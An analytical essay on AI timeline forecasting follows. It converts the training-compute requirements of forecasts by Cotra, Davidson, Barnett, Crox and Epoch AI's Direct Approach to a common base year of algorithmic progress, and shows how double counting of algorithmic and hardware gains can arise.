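*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* divides what people call algorithmic progress into five kinds. The last column of the table adds how each kind would affect a requirement stated in training FLOP.

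| Kind of progress | Examples | Size, according to the essay | Effect on a training requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | optimizers, mixture of experts | less than 10-fold since 2018, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction | lowers it, perhaps by a different factor at each scale |
| Longer context | ways to store and process long texts | important, but not estimated | may make long tasks learnable, with no obvious factor |
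| Optimization for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | perhaps 3- to 20-fold on one setup, with a ceiling | none, because the FLOP become cheaper or faster but no fewer |
| Data | expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | large, but uncertain | lowers it if the forecast assumed the older data and the new data suits TAI |
| New training goals and uses | human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | not expressed as efficiency | may change what a given amount of training can achieve |

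Only the core learning algorithm fits the conversion formula without further argument, and it contributes a modest factor. If most of a measured rate comes from data, the same saving might not be available in a run of 10^35 FLOP. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model may do better with a larger, less selective collection. Forethought cites an experiment in which filtering helped at small scales but became harmful with enough compute. The 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP could therefore shrink with scale, whereas the gain of transformers over LSTMs grows.

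Data and algorithms are also hard to separate in practice. In the discussion of the essay, one reader compared Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, with two families of open models from 2023. By this comparison, Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with about a tenth of the compute. The reader credited DeepMind's methods, but the essay's author thought Gopher's training data, which had some twenty times as much text from books, could explain the gap equally well. Either way, the older model was more efficient, so a base year describes the methods of a particular group of developers at least as much as a date.

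The conversion should exclude distillation because, as Epoch AI points out, it does not improve the capabilities of a new model trained with as much compute as the largest run so far.

Post-training is more contentious. One critic of the essay argued that training with human feedback or on reasoning problems counts as efficiency, because a small model with such training can match a larger one without it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pre-training compute, at a much higher cost per answer. This gain probably depends on scale too. Developers train reasoning by rewarding correct solutions, so a model that never finds one has nothing to learn from. Ho suspects that the technique would not have helped a model of GPT-2's size. The gain may therefore be zero at 10^21 FLOP and tenfold at the scale of recent models, and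 nobody has measured enough points in between to extrapolate to 10^35 FLOP.

### A factor, a range or no conversion

A single factor is good enough when the two base years are close, the methods belong to the same family and the correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. Converting the Direct Approach from 2022 to 2023 meets all three conditions. At a halving time of eight months, the correction is 0.45 OOM. Even if a scale effect doubled it to 0.9 OOM, it would be small compared with a standard deviation of 5 OOM or more. A single factor is also fairly safe for comparing forecasts that share a base year. Cotra's and Davidson's central figures, one OOM apart in 2020 FLOP, would be 0.9 OOM apart after a conversion with b/a = 1.1.

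Converting Cotra's requirement from 2020 to 2023 calls for a range. The central factor of 23 comes from models trained with at most about 10^25 FLOP, and a requirement of 10^35 lies well beyond them. If the gain is G1 at a requirement of R1, then at R it is

```
G = G1 × (R / R1)^(1 − a/b)
```

If G1 = 23 at R1 = 10^24, and b/a = 1.1 for the three years together, the factor at 10^35 is about 230. The high case of sixfold progress a year gives 216, so the range from 2.3 to 216 already allows for a scale effect of about this size. The lower end allows for gains from data that shrink as models grow. The range would not cover a change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers, which would raise the factor by about three orders of magnitude.

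A forecaster should therefore not convert across a change of that kind unless someone has compared both methods over a wide range of compute. Conversion also makes no sense if the old method stops improving before it reaches the target, because the gain is then undefined. The same is true if the measured saving comes mainly from distillation or from spending more computation on each answer. Cotra's evolution hypothesis is also poorly suited to conversion, because a factor measured on language models is weak evidence of how far algorithmic progress would shorten a search like evolution's.

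## How the same progress gets counted twice

Because better algorithms can either lower the requirement or raise effective compute, a forecast can credit the same improvement twice. Measured in OOM, the distance still to cover in year t is

```
distance = log10(R_b) − log10(P_t) − g × (t − b)
```

where R_b is the requirement with the algorithms of year b, P_t is the physical compute of the largest run, and g is the rate of algorithmic progress. The base year b appears in two terms and has to be the same year in both. A later b lowers the requirement and shrinks the last term by the same amount, so the distance stays the same.

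To avoid double counting, a forecaster can check whether the evidence behind the compute requirement already assumes each algorithmic improvement, and whether the supply of effective compute includes it. Exactly one of these should be true, because the improvement is counted twice if both are and left out if neither is. Improvements that make operations cheaper without reducing the number needed belong in FLOP per dollar instead.

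### Converting the requirement and still crediting the supply

At a halving time of eight months, the conversion factor of 23 turns a requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms into 4.4 × 10^34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. A run carried out in 2023 should then count at its physical size. If the forecaster multiplies it by 23 as well, the same three years of progress shorten the distance twice. For a physical run of 10^25 FLOP, the possibilities are:

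| Treatment | Requirement (FLOP) | Size credited to the run (FLOP) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in 2020 FLOP | 10^36 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 9.6 OOM |
| Everything in 2023 FLOP | 4.4 × 10^34 | 10^25 | 9.6 OOM |
| Progress counted twice | 4.4 × 10^34 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 8.3 OOM |
| Progress left out | 10^36 | 10^25 | 11 OOM |

None of the published forecasts makes this mistake in its simplest form. Davidson keeps the requirement fixed and treats all algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective also keeps the 2020 requirement fixed and corrects the annual growth of supply (3.6 times for physical compute and 3.0 times for algorithmic efficiency). Cotra's 2020 report instead lowers the requirement each year and counts only physical compute as supply.

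Mixing the two methods causes double counting. With a halving time of 2.5 years, Cotra's compute requirement for 2030 is 16 times lower than her requirement for 2020. A reader who compares the 2030 requirement with the effective compute in Davidson's simulation counts the factor of 16 twice.

Cotra's definition of the compute requirement may create a less obvious overlap. If the researchers she imagines can use methods they invent during their two to five years of work, a supply estimate that includes algorithmic progress from 2020 counts those methods again. At her own halving times, this double counting could amount to a factor of up to 5.7. If the definition strictly excludes those methods, there is no overlap, so this is more an ambiguity in her definition than a demonstrable error.

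### The Chinchilla correction

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found a better way to split compute between model size and data, often called the Chinchilla result. This improvement is convenient to trace because its size is fairly well known. For a range of compute budgets, Ho and colleagues calculated the lowest loss a developer could reach under the older scaling law, and then how much compute would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law. The better split reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. They did not use GPT-4 as the reference because its developers had probably already learned of the better split.

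The Direct Approach derives its compute requirement from the Chinchilla scaling law, so the requirement already includes Chinchilla's saving of a factor of 2 to 4. The projected supply of effective compute should therefore count algorithmic progress from 2022 at the earliest. Starting in 2020, perhaps to match Cotra's forecast, overstates every run's effective compute by a factor of 8 if algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every eight months. That factor of 8 includes Chinchilla's saving, which is then counted twice.

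Projecting forward from 2022 at a rate fitted to the years 2012 to 2023 doesn't count Chinchilla's gain twice, even though the rate reflects that gain. The projection does assume that later discoveries will be as valuable on average as the earlier ones, including Chinchilla. That may not hold, since developers can correct a particular mistake only once.

The doubt makes little difference to the rate. The fit by Ho and colleagues implies a total gain of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, and a factor of 4 is 14% of that on a log scale. Removing that factor lengthens an eight-month halving time to about 9.3 months, which lowers the efficiency projected after ten years by a factor of about four. This correction is probably too large, because about 80% of the models with known training compute in their data used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and at that scale Chinchilla reduces the compute needed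 by a factor of about two or less.

Epoch AI's own forecast does not count Chinchilla twice, because it takes its rate of algorithmic progress from computer vision and starts the algorithmic multiplier in 2022. Readers who modify the forecast could introduce this error.

### Lowering a requirement because current models are good

An impressive new model is a reason to lower estimates of the compute needed for TAI only if it is better than forecasters would have expected from its effective compute. Suppose a 2023 run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model as good as 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP would have produced with 2020 algorithms. That is the result to expect from a 23-fold improvement in algorithms, which a compute supply measured in 2020 FLOP already includes. Lowering the requirement as well would count the improvement twice.

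Crox's revision of Davidson's model is the most important published case to check, because he lowered the requirement on the strength of what late-2024 systems could do. His derivation runs as follows:

1. He estimated the physical compute of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, from its parameters and training tokens. The result was about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
2. He applied algorithmic progress of three times a year, which gave about 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP relative to 2022 algorithms. The increase is a factor of 17, or roughly two and a half years of progress.
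3. He used prices as a clue to the size of two models whose developers had not published it. This put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, at about 10^27. He took 10^27 as the level of late-2024 systems.
4. He judged that such systems could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, with 2.5% as his central estimate.
5. He used Davidson's estimates of how much more effective compute further automation takes, which are 2 OOM to go from 1% to 20% of tasks and 4 OOM from 20% to 100%.

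If each percentage point of automation in the first range takes the same number of orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute, 2.5% automation takes 0.6 OOM more compute than 1%. That leaves 5.4 OOM to full automation, and 10^27 × 10^5.4 is about 2.5 × 10^32. Crox's figure is 2 × 10^32.

The 10^27 and the field where Crox entered his result are both in 2022 FLOP, so their algorithmic units match. The remaining gap is the ratio between his requirement and his estimate of current systems. Past progress raises both by the same factor, so the gap is 5.3 orders of magnitude whatever rate of progress he assumes for 2022 to 2024.

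He would have double counted algorithmic progress if he had started from physical compute. A late-2024 system of 10^27 effective FLOP corresponds to about 6 × 10^25 physical FLOP, so the same steps would have given a requirement of 1.2 × 10^31 FLOP with late-2024 algorithms. Entering that number in the field for 2022 would have made the compute requirement for AGI 17 times lower than his evidence implied.

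One of his intermediate calculations does have a mismatch in the opposite direction, because it leaves out progress that the new requirement assumes. To isolate the effect of that requirement, Crox also ran it with the model's original growth rates, under which effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Starting from roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, supply would then reach only about 3 × 10^25 by the middle of 2024, far below the 10^27 he used to derive the requirement. The combined result is consistent, since his updated growth of 12 times a year brings supply to about 1.5 × 10^27 by the same date.

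The units of automation match less well than the units of compute. Crox's 2.5% refers to AI research tasks, whereas the gap was meant for cognitive tasks across the economy. Davidson assumes that hardware and software research is somewhat easier to automate than other tasks. In his model, systems that can automate 20% of AI research tasks can automate about 6% of all economic tasks. If the same proportion held at lower levels, late-2024 systems could automate about 0.75% of all tasks, and the requirement would be around 1.5 × 10^33 FLOP.

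The choice of percentage matters more. With 1% instead of 2.5%, the requirement is 10^33, and with 10% it is about 3 × 10^31. Crox admits that the percentage is hard to ground in data. He relies partly on a test by METR, which evaluates AI systems. In that test, the best models of late 2024 scored about as well on research engineering as people given roughly four hours.

Reasoning methods could still cause double counting in later revisions. The threefold rate comes from pre-training, so Crox's 10^27 leaves out much of what o1 gained from learning to reason. Leaving out this gain is consistent as long as the supply leaves it out too. A reader who decides that reasoning was worth a factor of ten and raises the supply accordingly also has to raise o1's effective compute to 10^28 and the requirement to 2 × 10^33. Keeping the old requirement would count the reasoning gain twice, once through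 o1's performance and once through the supply.

### Past runs in the Direct Approach

The Direct Approach also adjusts its requirement in the light of experience, by asking how surprising it is that no training run has yet produced TAI. Epoch AI models the arrival of TAI as a random event that becomes more likely per year as training runs grow. It uses three periods without TAI: eight years with runs of 10^17 FLOP, two years with 10^23 and one year with 10^25. If C is the size of the runs in a period and T is the proposed requirement, its description amounts to

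```
chance of no TAI so far = exp(−sum of [years × (C / T)^0.3])
```

A requirement that makes this chance small loses probability. The three runs enter at their physical size, although developers carried out the earlier ones with worse algorithms. If the runs date from about 2012, 2020 and 2023, the 10^23 run is worth only 4.4 × 10^21 in 2023 FLOP. Using its face value exaggerates how severely it tested small requirements. This is the reverse of double counting, because it pushes the estimated requirement up. The effect on the chance of no TAI so far is modest:

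| Requirement (FLOP) | Runs at face value | Runs converted to 2023 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 22% | 30% |
| 10^27 | 68% | 74% |
| 10^30 | 95% | 96% |
| 10^32 | 99% | 99% |

Most of the evidence comes from the 10^25 run, which needs no conversion to 2023 FLOP. If the requirement is in 2022 FLOP, as the scaling law behind it suggests, that run should count as 2.8 × 10^25. Counting the newest run as larger then roughly offsets counting the older ones as smaller, and the first two rows become 19% and 66%. This inconsistency in published work is therefore too small to matter for a distribution centred above 10^30 FLOP.

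Epoch AI lowers its requirements from an upper bound to a central estimate partly because "a more efficient means of automating high-quality reasoning may be developed" than imitating human reasoning. The lower requirement is correct if such a method already existed in 2022. But if no one has developed it yet, it is future algorithmic progress, which will be counted again on the supply side when it arrives.

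The reduction is about 2.8 OOM at the centre of the distribution. At the forecast's own central rates, that equals eight to ten years of algorithmic progress, potentially the largest double count in any of the three forecasts. The actual overlap is probably smaller, because part of the reduction comes from the fact that a system can be competent without passing for human, which requires no new method. A rate measured on image recognition might also exclude gains from switching away from imitation. Epoch AI doesn't divide the reduction between these reasons, so the overlap could be anywhere from nothing to the full 2.8 OOM.

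### Cheaper operations and fewer operations

Some technical improvements save money or time without reducing the number of operations. An example is lower precision, in which chips represent each number with 16 bits instead of 32 and so perform more operations per second. The gain belongs in FLOP per dollar, but how much of it appears there depends on the trend a forecaster uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used for training. It found the following growth in operations per second per dollar:

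| Type of operation | Doubling time | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4.4 years | 1.6-fold |
| 16-bit | 3.0 years | 2.0-fold |
| 16-bit, multiplication and addition fused into one step | 1.8 years | 3.2-fold |

A forecaster who uses the last of these trends should not add a separate gain for lower precision or for circuits specialised for this step. Epoch AI's forecast has a separate term for specialised hardware, which covers parallelism, memory and reduced precision. The term's central growth rate is about 0.1 OOM a year, or a doubling in three years. This counts progress twice only if the underlying GPU trend already reflects falling precision, in which case the overlap is at most a factor of about two over three years.

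The forecast caps this term at 250-fold. Its printed formula takes the larger of the projected gain and 250, which would apply the full 250-fold gain immediately. This is presumably a misprint, since the text describes a cap.

Overlap with the algorithmic trend is less likely than it seems. Ho and colleagues list FlashAttention, a time-saving method, among the algorithmic innovations of the period. But they estimate compute as six times parameters times tokens, which doesn't depend on how fast a chip runs, so the speed gain can't enter their rate directly. It can enter indirectly, because faster attention makes it practical to train on longer passages, which improves prediction. They estimate very roughly that longer passages reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. It is legitimate to count both the speed gain and the improvement from longer passages, since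 one makes operations faster and the other extracts more from each operation.

Comparisons of cost or training time are easier to misuse because they combine algorithmic progress with hardware progress. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 chips for about 15 days. By one later and very uncertain estimate, OpenAI could match that model with more than 400 times less hardware but only 170 times fewer operations. More efficient hardware accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4. A reader who divides a compute requirement by 400 and then applies a trend in FLOP per dollar counts that hardware improvement twice.

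Improvement in the share of a chip's peak speed that training runs achieve can also be counted twice, but this would add less than a factor of two. The share was about 30% for a 2019 system on a single chip, 46% for PaLM and around 40% for Llama 3.1.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

Two years after her report, Cotra raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35% (*Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, 2022). Some of her reasons affect how much compute is required, and others affect how much is available.

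Her main reason was that she had lowered the target. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, but by 2022 she thought that automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. If a field needs ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AIs that can do this research and engineering make the field's progress ten times faster, the scientist arrives after one year. Lowering the target reduces the compute requirement without assuming any algorithmic progress before the target is reached.

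She also expected weaker systems to speed up research before then, which raises supply. The two adjustments cover different periods, so they don't overlap. Davidson's simulation, however, already speeds up research as automation spreads. A reader who lowered its requirement for her reason and still waited for it to reach full automation would count some of the same progress twice.

Cotra's second change was to the effective horizon, or how long useful feedback takes. Her original short-horizon hypothesis averaged about 32 subjective seconds. In the update she gave significant weight to a model trained much like GPT-3, with a horizon of about one second, which would cut the computation for a model of a given size by a factor of 32. She describes this mainly as giving explicit weight to a possibility she had considered in 2020, so the change corrects the original requirement and passes the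 test. It might have failed if new training techniques had made the shorter horizon possible, because an estimate of supply that counted progress from 2020 might already include them.

She also raised her estimate of "2020 FLOP / $" by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. The label is misleading because 2020 is the year of the price, not of the algorithms. The change makes a run of 10^35 FLOP about ten times cheaper but leaves the requirement at 10^35 FLOP. She didn't change the growth rate, so the gain is counted only once, as a higher starting point.

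The Chinchilla result is harder to handle because it can enter her framework on both sides, with opposite effects. Her method fixes the size of the model, so the result raised her estimate of the data it would need, and she counted this as a reason for longer timelines. One reader objected that the old training method was still available, so learning a better one could only bring TAI closer. Another replied that this holds for a fixed loss but not for a fixed model size.

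Chinchilla therefore raises her compute requirement, but it also counts as a 2- to 4-fold saving in a rate of algorithmic progress measured on language models. A forecaster who holds the loss fixed should count Chinchilla once, as a gain. If the forecaster instead holds model size fixed and adds the extra data to the requirement, Chinchilla's saving should be removed from the supply, because the larger requirement is for a better-trained model than the one in the original estimate.

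Finally, Cotra shortened her timelines somewhat because progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. The test doesn't apply here because she adjusted her overall view rather than a single parameter. Another reader attributed much of the surprise to simple techniques combined with massive compute. To the extent that this is right, the evidence supports a higher estimate of the compute supply and gives no separate reason to lower the estimate of the compute required.

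### Leaving progress out

The opposite error is to compare a requirement in 2020 FLOP with the physical compute of a current run. If the largest run was 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and training compute has since grown fivefold a year, the largest run in 2026 uses about 10^27 FLOP. Comparing that directly with Cotra's central requirement of roughly 10^35 FLOP gives a shortfall of 8 OOM, which is too large because the requirement assumes 2020 algorithms. With an eight-month halving time, the compute needed for a given result halves nine times between 2020 and 2026. The 2026 run is therefore equivalent to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 units, and the shortfall is 5.3 OOM.

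How much this mistake matters depends on how fast algorithms improve. The correct shortfall is 7.3 orders of magnitude if the compute needed halves every 2.5 years, and 3.3 if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. No published forecast discussed here makes this mistake, but it is easy to make because trackers of training runs usually report physical compute.

The online version of Davidson's model probably does have a smaller omission, losing two years of algorithmic progress by treating his requirement in 2020 FLOP as 2022 FLOP. Crox's version avoids this because he replaced the number with one he had calculated in 2022 FLOP.

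## How much of the spread disappears

At the most plausible rate of algorithmic progress, converting the requirements to a common base year removes about a fifth of the range between the central estimates. The table shows each requirement in 2023 FLOP at three rates of progress. The compute needed halves every 2.5 years at the slow rate, halves every eight months at the middle rate, and falls by a factor of six every year at the fast rate. No forecaster has published these converted figures. They were calculated for this report by dividing each requirement by the conversion factor for its base year and rounding the exponents to one decimal place.

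| Estimate | Target | As published (base year) | 2023 FLOP, slow | 2023 FLOP, middle | 2023 FLOP, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | TAI | 10^35 (2020) | 10^34.6 | 10^33.6 | 10^32.7 |
| Davidson, main estimate | AGI | 10^36 (2020) | 10^35.6 | 10^34.6 | 10^33.7 |
| The same, with the website's label | AGI | 10^36 (2022) | 10^35.9 | 10^35.5 | 10^35.2 |
| Davidson's model, aggressive setting | AGI | 10^31 (2022) | 10^30.9 | 10^30.5 | 10^30.2 |
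| Barnett's first statement | TAI | 10^30 to 10^35 (2022) | 10^29.9 to 10^34.9 | 10^29.5 to 10^34.5 | 10^29.2 to 10^34.2 |
| Direct Approach, upper bound | TAI | 5 × 10^34 (2022) | 10^34.6 | 10^34.2 | 10^33.9 |
| Direct Approach, rescaled | TAI | 8 × 10^31 (2022) | 10^31.8 | 10^31.5 | 10^31.1 |
| Barnett's own view | TAI | 10^32 (2023) | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| Crox's revision of Davidson | AGI | 2 × 10^32 (2022) | 10^32.2 | 10^31.8 | 10^31.5 |

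Five of these rows are central estimates: Cotra's, Davidson's in 2020 FLOP, the rescaled Direct Approach, Barnett's own view and Crox's revision. The highest is Davidson's and the lowest is the rescaled Direct Approach, with a published gap of 4.1 orders of magnitude (OOM). Conversion reduces the gap to 3.9 OOM at the slow rate, 3.2 at the middle rate and 2.5 at the fast rate. The difference in units therefore accounts for 6%, 22% or 38% of the original gap.

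The five estimates form two groups. Cotra and Davidson, who use 2020 algorithms, estimate 10^35 and 10^36 FLOP, while the three later estimates all lie between 8 × 10^31 and 2 × 10^32. At the middle rate, conversion lowers the 2020 pair by 1.35 OOM and the later three by at most 0.45. This narrows the gap between the closest estimates in the two groups from 2.7 OOM to 1.6. The later three stay within about half an OOM of one another, but Barnett's view and the rescaled Direct Approach start from the same upper bound, so this is weaker evidence of agreement than three independent estimates would provide.

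### Davidson's requirement and Barnett's

Davidson's estimate of 10^36 FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms, while Barnett's estimate of 10^32 FLOP assumes 2023 algorithms. Converting Davidson's estimate to 2023 algorithms at the middle rate means dividing it by 23, which gives 4.4 × 10^34 FLOP. This reduces the gap between the two estimates from a factor of 10,000 (4 OOM) to a factor of about 440 (2.65 OOM).

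The table repeats the calculation at other rates. The last column treats Davidson's figure as 2022 FLOP, following the label on the model's website.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gap if Davidson's figure is in 2020 FLOP | Gap if it is in 2022 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2.5 years | 3.64 OOM | 3.88 OOM |
| 2 times a year | 3.10 OOM | 3.70 OOM |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.65 OOM | 3.55 OOM |
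| 6 times a year | 1.67 OOM | 3.22 OOM |
| 16 times a year | 0.39 OOM | 2.80 OOM |
| 60 times a year | 1.33 OOM, with Barnett's figure higher | 2.22 OOM |

If algorithmic progress were 16-fold a year, the two forecasts would nearly agree, and at 60-fold a year their order would reverse. Both rates are MIRI's figures for catch-up progress from 2023 onwards, so neither is defensible for this conversion, which covers 2020 to 2023. Progress would have to average about 22-fold a year over that period to close the gap completely, but the fast end of the 95% interval in the 2024 study of language models is only about 6-fold a year.

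An eight-month halving time is the best-supported rate for these three years. The threefold annual progress that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI's data leaves almost the same gap, 2.6 OOM. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of about fourfold a year "today". Applied to the earlier period, that would leave 2.2 OOM. The defensible range for the remaining gap runs from 1.7 OOM at the fast rate to 3.6 OOM at the slow rate.

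Davidson's model adds one OOM for full automation, which accounts for part of this remainder. Removing it leaves 1.65 OOM at the middle rate, a factor of about 45. Cotra's 10^35 and Barnett's 10^32 forecasts share a target, so the gap between them is also 1.65 OOM in 2023 FLOP, down from three OOM as published.

The base year assigned to Davidson's figure matters about as much as the rate of algorithmic progress. If 10^36 is in 2022 FLOP, its base year is only one year from that of Barnett's figure, and the middle rate reduces the gap from 4 OOM to 3.55. Even progress of 60 times a year would leave a gap of more than 2 OOM. The evidence behind Davidson's figure favours 2020, but a reader who accepts the website's 2022 label will conclude that conversion hardly matters for these two estimates.

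### A pair that moves apart

Conversion can also increase a disagreement. The aggressive setting of Davidson's model has a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, one OOM below Barnett's 10^32 with 2023 algorithms. Converting Davidson's figure to 2023 algorithms would lower it and widen the gap. In a 2023 forum discussion, a commenter compared the unconverted numbers when asking why Barnett gave TAI before 2030 a much lower probability than the aggressive setting did. The commenter thought that a one-OOM difference presumably didn't explain much.

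Converting the aggressive requirement to 2023 FLOP lowers it further. With an eight-month halving time, it becomes 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP, so the gap grows from 1 order of magnitude (OOM) to 1.45. The gap grows to 1.12 OOM at the slow rate and 1.78 OOM at the fast rate. Barnett's estimate that one 2023 FLOP was worth about two 2022 FLOP gives a gap of 1.30 OOM.

The commenter considered that the two forecasts had different targets. This difference widens the gap, because the aggressive setting has a lower compute requirement for a harder goal. Subtracting one OOM from that requirement to convert its target to TAI leaves the two figures 2.45 OOM apart at the middle rate, a factor of about 280. The compute requirements therefore explain more of the difference between the two forecasts than it appears from the published numbers.

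The base year is uncertain here too. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's aggressive estimate as about 10^31 with 2020 algorithms. If 2020 is the right base year, three years of progress separate this estimate from Barnett's, and at the middle rate the gap between them widens to 2.35 OOM before any adjustment for the target. An earlier base year brings Davidson's main estimate closer to Barnett's but moves the aggressive one further away.

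### When conversion narrows a gap

Let 10^x be the requirement with the earlier base year, a, and 10^y the requirement with the later base year, b. At a shared rate of g OOM a year:

```
converted gap = (x − y) − g × (b − a)
```

As long as algorithms improve, the last term is positive, and conversion lowers the estimate with the earlier base year relative to the later one. This narrows the gap only if the later estimate is the lower of the two, and otherwise widens it. If both have the same base year, the gap stays the same.

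The gap between the two estimates closes when the algorithmic progress between their base years, g × (b − a), equals their original difference, x − y. With more progress, the order reverses, and with more than twice as much, the estimates end up further apart than they started. The choice of common year doesn't affect the gap, because each further year lowers both estimates by the same amount.

This overshoot happens at ordinary rates when two estimates start close together. Cotra's central estimate is 10^35 FLOP, and the Direct Approach's upper bound is 5 × 10^34. Without their base years, these figures look inconsistent, since an upper bound should not lie below another forecaster's central estimate for the same target. At the middle rate, Cotra's estimate becomes 4.4 × 10^33 in 2023 FLOP and the bound becomes 1.8 × 10^34, about four times as high. Any rate above about 1.4 times a year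 puts the bound above Cotra's estimate, and at the slow rate the two are nearly equal. Conversion at the middle rate thus removes the apparent contradiction, but it doubles the distance between the two figures from 0.3 OOM to 0.6.

Conversion also reverses the order of Crox's revision and Barnett's view. The published figures are 2 × 10^32 for Crox and 10^32 for Barnett, and the converted ones are about 7 × 10^31 and 10^32. Both gaps are too small to mean much.

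Some of the widest disagreements remain after converting estimates to a common base year. One commenter on Davidson's model proposed replacing its requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 3 × 10^29, the median from a scenario the commenter had earlier written using Cotra's framework. If the commenter kept Cotra's base year, both numbers assume 2020 algorithms. In that case, they are 6.5 orders of magnitude apart whichever base year is used, because Davidson and the commenter disagree about how hard AGI is to build.

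### The spread inside each forecast

A shift of 1.35 OOM is small compared with the uncertainty each forecaster reports. Conversion doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because dividing a distribution by a constant factor moves it without making it narrower.

If Cotra's hypotheses are ordered by compute and their overlap is ignored, her cumulative probability reaches 25% at the short-horizon hypothesis, which has a median of 10^32 FLOP, and 75% within the long-horizon hypothesis, at around 10^37 FLOP. The middle half of her distribution therefore covers roughly five orders of magnitude. Davidson uses her distribution, so his uncertainty is about the same. Cotra's central estimate is more stable than this range suggests. Astral Codex Ten argues that the highest and lowest hypotheses largely cancel out, so keeping only the hypothesis with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the model's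 estimates.

The rescaled Direct Approach has a standard deviation of about 5 OOM, more than ten times the 0.45 OOM that converting from 2022 to 2023 subtracts at the middle rate. The earlier calculation of the upper bound held the scaling law fixed, but Epoch AI gives each of the scaling law's exponents a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising only β, from 0.28 to 0.33, lowers the bound from 5 × 10^34 FLOP to about 7 × 10^31. This 2.8 OOM drop is twice the reduction from three years of algorithmic progress at the middle rate.

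The exponents are open to doubt. Convergence Analysis, which studies AI scenarios, reported in 2024 that Epoch AI's researchers had tried to replicate the scaling law and found inconsistencies in the published data. Barnett also recognized that scientific work might be harder to learn than the internet text used to derive the law, and suggested that a forecaster could add perhaps two OOM to allow for this.

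Barnett's distribution is narrower, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. He gave perhaps a 15% chance that 10^29 FLOP would be enough, which fits a normal distribution centered on 10^32 with that standard deviation. Without conversion, Davidson's figure of 10^36 is at about the 91st percentile of Barnett's distribution, which implies a 9% chance that the requirement is at least that large. Converting to 2023 FLOP at the middle rate lowers Davidson's figure to the 81st percentile, and then adjusting for the target lowers it to about the 71st. The central estimates still differ by a factor of 45, but each is well within the range the other forecaster considers possible.

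The spread that remains after conversion comes from differences in targets and kinds of evidence, and from comparing upper bounds with central estimates. Forecasters with the same target can also define the compute requirement differently. Barnett defined it as the size of the largest training run in the year before TAI transforms the economy, assuming that nobody acts to delay it. He expected deployment to take one to three years after training. His 10^32 may therefore be higher than the smallest sufficient run, which is what Cotra was estimating. Correcting for this would widen the gap between their estimates again, but their figures don't show by how much.

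### Comparisons that others have made

Published comparisons of these models have mostly avoided the unit problem by comparing arrival dates. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024) describes Cotra's method and the Direct Approach in detail, then compares their median dates, which are about two decades apart. Epoch AI's January 2023 review of timeline models also compares median years. Davidson compares his median date with Cotra's, although their compute requirements already share a base year and he could have compared those directly.

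*Timelines to Transformative AI* lists the computation for each of Cotra's hypotheses, but several of the figures are lower than the medians in Epoch AI's summary. It gives 10^24 FLOP for the lifetime hypothesis instead of 10^28, 10^30 for the short horizon instead of 10^32, and 10^33 for the medium horizon instead of 3 × 10^34. The 10^24 figure is about what a brain would compute in 32 years at 10^15 FLOP per second, so it seems to leave out Cotra's upward adjustments.

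With the same weights, the lower figures put her combined median at about 10^33, two orders of magnitude below the estimate used here. Converting it at the middle rate would then give 4.4 × 10^31 in 2023 FLOP, below Barnett's 10^32. Choosing between two summaries of the same report can therefore change the estimate more than converting it to a common base year.

Some comparisons use FLOP. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, Crox describes his reduction of Davidson's requirement as "almost 4 OOM", which is correct only if both figures are in 2022 FLOP.

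Barnett called the Direct Approach's bound of about 10^35 FLOP much lower than the 10^41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution hypothesis. The bound assumes 2022 algorithms, while Cotra's figure assumes 2020 algorithms. Converting her figure to 2022 algorithms at the middle rate of progress would reduce the difference from 6 orders of magnitude to 5.1, so the bound would still be much lower.

In the discussion of Barnett's forecast, one critic measured the distance to TAI in jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The critic read the Direct Approach's requirement as 10^35 FLOP, ten OOM above GPT-4, and divided by the two OOM between the models to get five jumps. But this divided a gap in effective FLOP by a jump in physical FLOP. Barnett replied that the jump was more like three OOM once better algorithms were included. At three OOM per jump, the critic's five jumps become 3.3, and Barnett's own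 estimate is 2.3 jumps away. Davidson's requirement is 3.2 jumps above GPT-4 after conversion at the middle rate and 3.7 without conversion.

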